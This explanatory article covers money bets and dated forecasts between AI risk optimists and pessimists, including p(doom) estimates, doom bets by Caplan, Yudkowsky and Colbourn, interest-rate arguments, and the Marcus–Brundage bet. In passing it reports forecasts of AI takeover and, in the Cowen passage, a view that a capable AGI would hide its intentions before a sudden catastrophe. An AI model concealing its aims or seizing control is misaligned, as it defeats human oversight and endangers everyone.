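# Public bets and registered predictions between AI risk optimists and pessimists

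## Who disagrees about what, and how a bet expresses it

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Most of the argument takes place in essays and interviews, which rarely settle anything. Since the 2010s, some participants have also bet money against each other, published their odds, or recorded dated forecasts with terms that anyone could check. The best-known precedent is a 1980 wager between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the price of metals. In one of the earliest AI bets, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

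AI risk pessimists give a substantial probability to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while optimists think that probability is very small. In practice, people use the two words for at least three disagreements: how dangerous advanced AI is, how soon it will come, and how abruptly. Someone can be pessimistic about one and optimistic about another, and most bets test only one.

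### Danger, timing and abruptness

People in the field usually express the danger as a probability, which they call, half in jest, "p(doom)", but they define doom differently. *p(doom)*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, separates extinction from catastrophe, which it defines as an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. Extinction would require killing every human, while catastrophe is much easier to imagine. For example, criminals could use AI to shut down the American power grid, and the United States could wrongly blame Russia, leading to war. Even one person may give different probabilities for different outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave a 22% chance that AI would take over. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and 46%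 to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period. Anyone betting with him on "doom" would have to specify which of these outcomes they meant.

The disagreement about timing is mostly about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* give Christiano's estimates for advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, then researchers at the institute Epoch AI, instead forecast when economic growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett's median as 2035–2040 and Erdil's as 2055–2060. Erdil thought machines would find common sense, physical work and sustained independent action harder than mathematics or coding. A capability sceptic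 is someone who expects AI abilities to grow slowly, whatever they think of the danger. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

One disagreement is about how abrupt the "takeoff" would be, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such definitions, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Christiano proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky does not expect this, and in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021)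 he describes growth staying at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Both men take the danger seriously but disagree about what the years before it would look like.

Forecasters can estimate how abruptly AI will advance without giving a calendar date. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the gap between when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four and 75% that it lasts less than ten.

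Marcus shows that a person's estimate of the danger from AI can rise while their view of the technology stays the same. In May 2025 he thought extinction by AI vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put it at "maybe 3%". He raised his estimate because he feared that a powerful and reckless person could spread AI and robots that nobody could properly control, not because of any leap in AI ability. He still called the newest model from Elon Musk's company a long way from AGI. He has not joined the pessimists since. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 but insisted that AI carries many real risks.

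Marcus's opponent in a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 is Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They disagree sharply about how fast AI will progress, but in their announcement, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, both voice concern about safety. Brundage expects very rapid progress by default, but doubts that this pace is ideal and wants "brakes" put in place. Marcus worries about rapid progress without matching progress on alignment. A win for Brundage would therefore not reassure an AI risk optimist, and it might well leave both bettors more worried.

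Caplan, by contrast, is relaxed on every count. He called the fear of AI doom "fanciful" in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad. Barnett's view of the danger is less clear. The notes to his conversation with Erdil, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, describe a move away from "utopia vs. doom" stories towards economic forces and many separate AI agents. Greg Colbourn, who advocates halting AI development, is at the pessimistic extreme. He took the pessimist's side of a 2024 bet on whether AI would kill everyone by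 the end of 2027.

| Bettor | How dangerous | How soon | How abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Doom is a "fanciful" worry | Nothing dramatic soon | Gradual, over decades |
| Yudkowsky | Expects AI to kill everyone | His bet with Caplan runs to 2030 | Ordinary growth, then sudden death |
| Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Gradual, with the economy speeding up first |
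| Marcus | Extinction about 3%; more worried about catastrophe | Bets against near-AGI by the end of 2027 | Fears rapid progress that outruns alignment |
| Brundage | Concerned enough to want "brakes" | Strongly confident of near-AGI by the end of 2027 | Very rapid progress by default |
| Karnofsky | Undecided between very good and very bad | Something unprecedented by 2044 | World output at least quadruples, or at least halves |
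| Barnett | Sceptical of "utopia vs. doom" stories | 2035–2040 for US growth above 5% | Change through markets and many agents |
| Colbourn | Bet on human extinction | By the end of 2027 | Within a few years of the bet |

### How odds carry a belief

Suppose someone wins W if an event happens and loses L if it does not. If they give the event probability p, their expected gain is pW − (1 − p)L. This is zero at the bet's break-even probability, p = L/(L + W). Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that should expect to profit.

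In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) gives an example from geology. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915, and his peers dismissed it as impossible. He died an intellectual outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists accepted the theory. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to bet on his own vindication at 1–4 odds, risking 1 to win 4. The bet breaks even at a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so by offering it Wegener would be claiming publicly that his theory has at least a 20% chance. A geologist who takes the other side risks 4 to win 1 and needs to be at least 80% sure that Wegener is wrong.

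If Wegener risks 1 unit to win 4 and thinks his chance is 50%, he expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 units. A geologist who takes the other side and puts Wegener's chance at 5% expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 units. Both expect to gain, so both can accept the bet. A geologist who had called the theory impossible but secretly put its chance at 30% would expect to lose and would have to decline, which would cast doubt on his public claim.

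An accepted bet shows only the minimum probability that each side assigns to winning. Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%. The bet makes sense for Marcus if he sees at least a 9% chance that Brundage is wrong. His acceptance therefore reveals very little about how confident he is, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

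A forecaster who will take either side of a bet at the same odds has named a probability and has no stake in the outcome. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1 (a probability between 75% and 80%), and could toss a coin to decide which.

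The formula assumes that losing a dollar matters as much as winning one, which is reasonable for $100 but much less so for someone's savings. It also assumes that the loser will pay and that neither side has other bets or investments that depend on the result. Tabarrok gives a counterexample to that last assumption in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*. The economist Noah Smith made bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot for betting, but he had arranged the bets so that he could not lose. Neither bet revealed what he believed. Tabarrok thinks such cases are rare because most personal bets cannot be hedged elsewhere.

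Bets are also harder to arrange when people's beliefs are unsteady. Christiano has said that he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Someone whose estimates vary this much would sensibly accept only odds that look good across the whole range, which rules out many bets with people who disagree only moderately.

### The case for betting in public

In 1990, Hanson argued that academia rewards people for telling a good story more than for being right. He wanted scholars to stake their reputations in a way that conserves credit, so that those who support every fashionable claim lose credit on the false ones and those who are right against the majority gain the most. Chemical physicians shut out of the medical schools had proposed a similar bet around 1651, challenging their rivals to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each and count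 the funerals, with 300 florins at stake on both sides. Hanson proposed markets on scientific questions, where the current odds would serve as a public measure of expert opinion.

Tabarrok argued that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because a bet costs a bluffer more, on average, than it costs someone who knows the subject. He later added that the prospect of a bet makes people more careful and precise before any money changes hands. Caplan, who is harsher, recalls in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) that as a young man he thought only fools bet, and he credits Hanson with convincing him that "people who don't bet are knaves". He also values the record that bets leave behind, because it helps readers find accurate commentators without having to weigh everyone's arguments. A milder version of the principle appears on LessWrong, a discussion site where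 much of the AI risk debate takes place. It holds that a person offered a bet should generally either accept it or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has for years resisted the idea of an obligation to bet, which he fears would be a tax on ideas. Caplan partly concedes this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, but answers that the burden falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen also argues that small personal bets bring mainly pride, much like cheering for a sports team, and that how people spend their money and time is better evidence of what they believe. Tabarrok answers that there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so an investment portfolio can reveal only a few coarse beliefs.

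Cowen seems right that a $100 bet between well-paid professionals is a weak financial incentive. The claim that betting makes people more precise holds up better, because it does not depend on the size of the stake. Caplan called his first account of the disagreement with Karnofsky "vague poetry". To bet on it, they had to agree on specific terms. Karnofsky is predicting that in at least one year by the end of 2044, gross world product (the world's total economic output in a year) will be at least four times its 2024 level or no more than half of it.

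### Money, reputation and the public record

A money bet has an opponent, agreed terms and a payment. A bet for reputation also has an opponent and agreed terms, but the loser owes only a public concession. Many AI bets combine the two. For example, if Caplan or Karnofsky dies before their bet is settled, the financial stakes are cancelled, but a backup adjudicator still names an official winner.

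A registered prediction is a dated public forecast with stated terms. It can be made with or without money, and it needs no opponent. For example, anyone can give a probability on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. An early snapshot of 54 forecasters put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. The remaining 17% for Brundage is far below the 91% he needs to break even. Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025.

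Forecasts of this sort take little effort to make, and they can state an exact probability, whereas a bet only puts a limit on the bettor's probability. But nobody on the other side has a reason to object to loose wording. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades a collection of these forecasts, shows how much wording matters. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's "o" series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, and this is graded "False". Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" is graded "Mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. An opponent with money at stake would have asked Musk to specify what AI would be smarter at before agreeing to a bet.

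A bet between an AI risk optimist and an AI risk pessimist must meet three conditions. It must offer each of them a payoff worth having, which is a problem when the event they are betting on would kill the winner. It must rest on a statement that a judge can call true or false by a given date. And the two people must assign that statement probabilities far enough apart for some odds to attract both. One person can put extinction at 90% and another at 1% and still have nothing to bet on in the next five years, because they expect much the same from that period.

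## Bets on the end of the world

Suppose an AI risk pessimist bets $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. They lose $100 if they are wrong, but they can't collect if they are right, because everyone is dead. The break-even probability is L/(L + W), where L is the possible loss and W is the value of the winnings. Here W is zero, so the break-even probability is 100%. Longer odds do not help, because even a $10,000 payout would be worth nothing to them. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should refuse this bet, so we can't infer what they believe from a refusal.

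A prepaid bet avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. The pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world survives. The pessimist can therefore spend the money before the predicted end, and the optimist profits if it doesn't come. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls betting on the end of the world "easy" for this reason.

Yudkowsky suggested a version of this years before his bet with Caplan. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2020 would receive an ounce of gold a year until then and pay back two ounces a year for the following decade. Hanson objected that such contracts would mostly reveal interest rates, and Yudkowsky added a note to his proposal conceding that it would not work. People have made such bets anyway, and Hanson's objection applies to all of them.

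### What Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed

Caplan sent the $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT. If the official price index becomes unusable, the two will agree on another or ask a third party to decide. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

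Most of the terms define what "ended" means. Yudkowsky cares most about humanity's "cosmic endowment", the resources of the universe that people or their descendants might one day put to good use. The world counts as ended, and Caplan loses, only if an AGI outside human control is diverting the vast bulk of those resources to things of little human value and no biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth.

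That makes the bet easy to judge, but it excludes much of what pessimists fear. AI could kill most of humanity, or take permanent control of the survivors, and Yudkowsky would still owe the money. Caplan also wins if a person in control of an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if someone releases an AGI with good intentions and it ends the world. If everything looks normal on the day, the world counts as intact, even if someone argues that we live in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is deceiving us. Caplan would have been happy to bet against every kind of apocalypse at the same odds, since he could not collect after any of them.

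In a comment under the announcement, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own record of losing by having Caplan bet on human survival. The terms required Caplan to mention this aim when he announced the bet. In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability of doom, although he added that the world lasting until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. The best-known doom bet was therefore partly a joke, and its odds are poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed.

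Another commenter on Caplan's announcement said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. The bet tests how dangerous such an AI would be more than how soon it will arrive. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. Ignoring interest, he should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of such an AI arriving and leaving the world intact is below 1%.

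### Greg Colbourn's two bets

The largest of the three main doom bets began after Vasco Grilo, who had sent 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, came to think that animal welfare was a better use of the money. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he looked for someone very worried about AI with whom he could make a profitable bet. He puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn, who took the bet, had told him that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom, once it arrived, was about 90%.

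Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation from April 2024 to December 2027. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation of his choice. If he cannot decide, for example because he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named, which in the post is the animal charity The Humane League. The bet's title mentions AI but the repayment terms do not, so extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic, would also cancel the debt.

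Colbourn then accepted a second bet, this time with Caplan, who announced it on 21 April 2026. Caplan had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are those that Yudkowsky accepted in 2017. Caplan thought this was a much better deal for him than the 2017 bet, since he would double his money in under four years. He also thought AI pessimists should prefer it, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people had expected.

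### How much pessimism each bet requires

Let X be the sum the optimist pays now, Y the sum the pessimist repays after T years (in money of the same purchasing power), and p the probability of doom before then. A debt due in the future is less of a burden than the same debt due today, because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. If r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, then owing Y in T years is equivalent to owing Y/(1 + r)^T today. The pessimist has to pay only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. Their expected gain is therefore

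X − (1 − p) × Y/(1 + r)^T

and this is zero when

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T/Y.

That is the break-even probability of doom. A pessimist who thinks doom is more likely than that gains from the bet, unless they have a better source of money.

For the 2017 bet, X is $100, Y is $200 and T is 13 years. If the interest rate is zero, the threshold is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. At 2% a year, $100 grows to $129 in 13 years, and the threshold falls to 35%. At 5%, it grows to $189, and the threshold falls to 6%. At about 5.5%, it grows to $200, and the threshold is zero. The bet's implied interest rate is therefore about 5.5%, the rate on an ordinary loan with the same two payments.

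All three bets double the money, but the later ones do it much faster.

| Bet | Paid first | Repaid, in real terms | Years | Implied rate | Threshold at 0% | Threshold at 2% | Threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

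The contrast is sharper when the risk is stated per year. At an interest rate of 5%, the pessimist in the 2017 bet needed to expect just under a 0.5% chance of doom each year, while the pessimist in the 2026 bet needs to expect about 13%.

Fast progress in AI could raise a pessimist's estimate, as Caplan says, but it would have to raise the estimate for the period from 6% to 40% to make the new bet as attractive as the old one at that interest rate. Most pessimists in the AI risk debate give estimates far below 40%. Christiano, for example, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and that includes takeovers after 2030 and takeovers that some humans would survive.

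Caplan remarks that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" but that nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Colbourn. This seems to me only weak evidence against the disciples' sincerity, because the end date and the doubling of the money are fixed, so the terms get worse for the pessimist every year. At 5% interest, someone who accepted them eight years before the end date would need a 26% chance of doom to break even.

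### When a doom bet is only a loan

In a comment on Caplan's first announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. He pointed out that if the world ends, nobody has to repay a mortgage either. Sumner thought the bet made sense as a way for two prominent people to go on record, but said that without the public debate it was "really just a loan".

Caplan read the bet in a similar way, describing it as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". If rates rose to that level, he could double his $100 by 2030 without Yudkowsky's help. An apocalypse would make his savings and his winnings equally worthless, so the chance of doom doesn't affect the comparison, and the bet is better than saving whenever it pays more interest. Even someone who feared doom by 2030 should prefer Caplan's side of the bet to a savings account paying 2%,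 if they had already decided to save the $100.

Two people can therefore make this trade even if they agree about AI. Suppose that Ann and Ben both put the chance of doom by 2030 at 1%. Ann has savings that earn 2% a year after inflation, while Ben pays 8% on his debts. If Ann gives Ben $100 in 2017 on Caplan's terms, she gets $200 back in 2030 instead of the $129 her savings would have grown to. Ben uses the money to pay off debt that would have grown to $272, and owes Ann $200 instead. Both gain, and an observer who took the bet as a measure of their beliefs would wrongly conclude that Ben thought doom was more likely than Ann did.

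People who disagree substantially about the risk may also fail to agree on a bet. A pessimist whose interest rate is 2% should have accepted the 2017 terms only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. A pessimist who put it at 30% should have refused, even if the optimist offering the bet put it at zero.

In *The Economics of Faith*, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used a prediction that the world would end on a fixed date to separate beliefs from impatience. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that the world's final ordeal would begin on 21 May 2011, after which money would be useless. The economists offered his followers either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but set no date for it. Each person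 named the smallest later payment they would wait for.

The typical Adventist asked for $7. Of the 23 followers of Camping in the analysis, all but one preferred $5 at once to any sum on offer, including $500. If the two groups are equally patient, the Adventists' answers show that money four weeks away is worth about 5/7 of money today. A follower who is indifferent between $5 now and $500 later must then satisfy

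5 = 5/7 × (1 − p) × 500

which gives a p of 98.6%. This is a minimum, since most of them might have turned down more than $500. The participants made their choices in private, so they had little reason to put on a show of faith, though the sample was small. None of the AI bets has a comparison group like this. Without one, it is hard to tell whether someone who takes money now fears 2030 or just wants the money.

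### Cheaper loans and unpaid debts

The most common objection to taking the pessimist's side is that pessimists could borrow elsewhere on better terms. As Sumner noticed, nobody collects a bank loan after the end of the world. So a pessimist who can borrow at 6% should never accept a prepaid bet that costs 21%, however likely they think doom is. A pessimist with savings can do even better by spending them.

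Grilo reasonably answers that a pessimist should borrow from banks until further loans cost as much as the bet, and then use both. Someone who refuses an otherwise worthwhile bet because cheaper loans exist should be taking out more loans. But this is a better defense of prepaid bets in general than of Colbourn's. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years, instead of €20,000 plus inflation under the bet.

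Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. He also preferred a bet to an ordinary loan because he wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and because he thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. He saw the money as a way to make doom less likely, which would be worth more than any repayment if it worked. Some commenters disliked this, and one thought it slightly bad for people to present a money-losing bet as a statement of belief when they mainly want publicity for a cause.

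Colbourn's stated beliefs roughly fit the terms. By Grilo's account, his median date for extinction was a little after January 2028. Ignoring interest, he therefore expected to lose slightly on the bet, since he received 10,000 and had slightly more than an even chance of owing 20,000. But he also said he expected his investments to more than double over the period if the world survived. Anyone who can earn that much on borrowed money would profit from these terms even if they were certain there would be no doom. Colbourn said this was not his main reason, and I have no reason to doubt him, but we can't tell from the terms alone whether he was motivated by his beliefs about extinction or by the expected investment returns.

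The optimist's main worry is that the pessimist will not pay. One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question about the 2017 bet was whether both men, or their estates, would remember and bother to settle it. Another noted that Yudkowsky's risk of default was probably linked to his beliefs about AI. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for afterwards, so a more sincere pessimist is less likely to have the money in 2030.

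Grilo addressed this with a calculation. He keeps his investments in a fund that tracks global stocks, which have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, that rate would multiply his money by 1.20. Full repayment would double it, so the bet beats the stock market as long as he expects to receive at least 60% of the repayment. He expected about 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn.

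Lenders usually protect themselves with collateral, but it works badly here. If Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have €10,000 less to use before the end of the world than if he had never made the bet. Several people made this point in the discussion of Grilo's post, and one credited it to Yudkowsky. They thought Colbourn would do better to give his own money directly to PauseAI. A claim on a house, or any other pledge that doesn't reduce what the pessimist can spend, avoids the problem in principle. Colbourn had considered that but had heard that a court probably would not enforce it. Grilo relied instead on Colbourn's public reputation. Colbourn said he valued it more than the sums at stake and rejected the suggestion that a true pessimist would spend the money and default.

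Some pessimists also doubt that money is worth much to them. It has little use in the last weeks before extinction, and it may lose its value earlier, once nobody can change the outcome. Prepayment partly addresses this, because the pessimist in the 2017 bet had up to 13 years to spend the money. But $100 buys very little fun or safety research. A pessimist who has enough to live on, and no project that more money would help, gets hardly anything from the upfront payment and still has to repay double if the world survives.

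### Should a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

Optimists have also used loans, which are a substitute for doom bets, to question whether pessimists believe their own forecasts. Caplan says AI pessimists would obviously borrow heavily if they took their own view seriously, but he has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years. The psychologist Paul Bloom told a similar story about a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he was still saving for retirement and his children's education, the professor avoided the question.

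How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how pessimistic they are. A simple example is someone with 40 years left to live and a fixed amount to spend over them. The example assumes that there is no interest and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who already spends twice as much. If this person expects no doom, they should spend the same amount every year. If they give doom a 30% chance, spread over the next ten years, they can expect to live for about 29 of the 40 years. They should then spend about 36% more per year at first, and if the world survives the decade, they end up spending about 5% less per year than if they had expected no doom. The change is noticeable, but most of it could come from saving less, and other people might never see it.

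Now suppose the same person gives doom a 90% chance within five years. They can expect to live only about five and a half more years, and should at first spend about seven times as much as before. Caplan's charge is strong against people with beliefs like this, including Bloom's professor, but much weaker against those who put the danger at 10% or 30%, who make up a large part of the worried camp.

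Even a pessimist who is nearly certain of disaster has some replies to Caplan. Lenders rarely offer large unsecured loans that are mostly repaid many years later, so the borrowing he has in mind may not be available. A pessimist may also prefer to spend their time and money on preventing the disaster. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, finds that many prominent pessimists do this, but notes that the prominent ones may not be typical.

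The same post gives several reasons why pessimists live so conventionally. If they spend their savings and doom comes a few years later than they predicted, they may run out of money first. They also don't know what kind of disaster to prepare for, and a collapse that leaves survivors calls for very different preparations from a sudden extinction. The post's main explanation is social norms. A pessimist who cashed in a pension to pay for a farewell tour and a bunker would find it harder to persuade policymakers. According to the post, people who learn that they are dying of an illness also change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, though nobody would doubt that they believe the diagnosis.

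One commenter borrowed a principle from card games, that a losing player should plan for the draws that could still save them. By this reasoning, if there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight, it makes sense to plan for the other 5%, when retirement savings will be useful. I think this explains why a pessimist should keep some savings, but not why they should keep as much as everyone else. Money spent before the disaster is worth something too, and the calculation above already allows for the chance of survival.

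The behavior of Camping's followers suggests that sincere believers change how they handle money when the date is close and they are nearly certain. Augenblick and colleagues mention press reports of believers spending down their savings and closing their businesses, and several participants told them of similar decisions. Most AI pessimists have neither a date nor that much certainty. Their ordinary mortgages are therefore decent evidence that few of them are nearly sure of doom within a few years, but poor evidence about whether they sincerely believe in a moderate risk.

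### What interest rates can reveal

Caplan's charge concerns individuals, but there is a version of it for whole markets. If many investors expected AI to transform or destroy the world soon, they would want to save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, using a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

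r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they may not live to see it. σ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. AI that goes well raises r by raising g, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. AI that goes badly raises r by raising ρ, because people are less likely to live to use their savings. In the simplest version of the model, an extra 3% chance of extinction each year would add about three percentage points to the real interest rate.

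With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a growth rate of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If investors knew that growth was about to reach 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and in the autumn of 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or market prices are badly wrong. If prices are wrong, anyone who knows better could borrow cheaply or profit by betting that rates will rise. They roughly estimate that the mistake would be worth at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later turned the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

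Their evidence is stronger for growth than for extinction risk. They plot real interest rates in four countries against economic growth over the following decades and see a clear relationship, though they ran no formal statistical tests. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction risk, so they rely on how individuals behave when their life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results seem to conflict with the claim that the dying barely change their spending. Perhaps people respond more when they have decades to plan for an early death than when they have months.

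Yudkowsky replies that a trader who foresees doom cannot profit from it. Traders usually move prices early because they expect to sell at a profit once everyone else agrees with them. If AI kills everyone without much warning, they never get the chance to sell. A bond trader who bets on doom and is wrong will also look foolish and may be fired. On this view, low interest rates show only that traders do not expect the public to become convinced of imminent doom in the next few years. Yudkowsky accepts that someone who knew the world would end in 2030 should stop saving for retirement, but he denies that they could use that knowledge to make money in the bond market.

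This is a serious objection, but it depends on an abrupt takeoff. If AI first speeds up the economy for several years, as Christiano expects, interest rates should rise before any catastrophe, and traders who predicted the rise would have time to collect. The three economists allow for the exception, but say that anyone who relies on it has to believe both that the takeover will be very sudden and that markets are poor at anticipating it. The objection also doesn't apply to a pessimist who takes out a loan, since a borrower benefits from the money at once and doesn't need anyone else to agree.

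Inferring a fear of doom from interest rates also has problems. Fear of a disaster that destroys wealth but leaves people alive may push rates down, because frightened people save more. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this effect. If investors feared both extinction and lesser catastrophes, rates could therefore move little. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the other half of the argument, about economic growth, on the grounds that growth "is not really one thing".

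High rates would be ambiguous as well. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over paid work, the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In this model, expecting such AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, without any fear of extinction. A sudden rise in real rates would therefore be evidence against capability sceptics, but it would not settle the dispute between people who expect powerful AI to go well and those who expect it to kill them. Caplan's reading of his own bet has the same problem. If investors came to expect an AI boom and real rates rose above 5.5%, he would have done better to invest his $100, even if the world survived and Yudkowsky paid in full.

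In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen responds to the many pessimists who say that nobody can bet against the market on an apocalypse. He argues that they could profit from signs of deterioration beforehand and give the money to people in need while there was still time. At a conference in Berkeley, many pessimists told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a sufficiently capable AGI would hide its intentions.

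That answer defends them against the charge of ignoring easy profits, but it leaves them little to bet on except the end of the world. Pessimists who do expect visible steps before then have more options. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends that they bet on those steps, since someone who has been right about several earlier developments will be more convincing about the last one.

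## The Marcus–Brundage bet: ten tasks by the end of 2027

Many pessimists expect AGI to arrive before any catastrophe, which makes it an obvious thing to bet on, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. Marcus and Brundage therefore bet on ten tasks instead. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They announced the bet on 30 December 2024, and it is still open.

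### How the list came about

The tasks come from two bets that Marcus offered Elon Musk, who answered neither offer. In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that the term was too vague for a bet. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term in its current sense, said he was happy with this definition.

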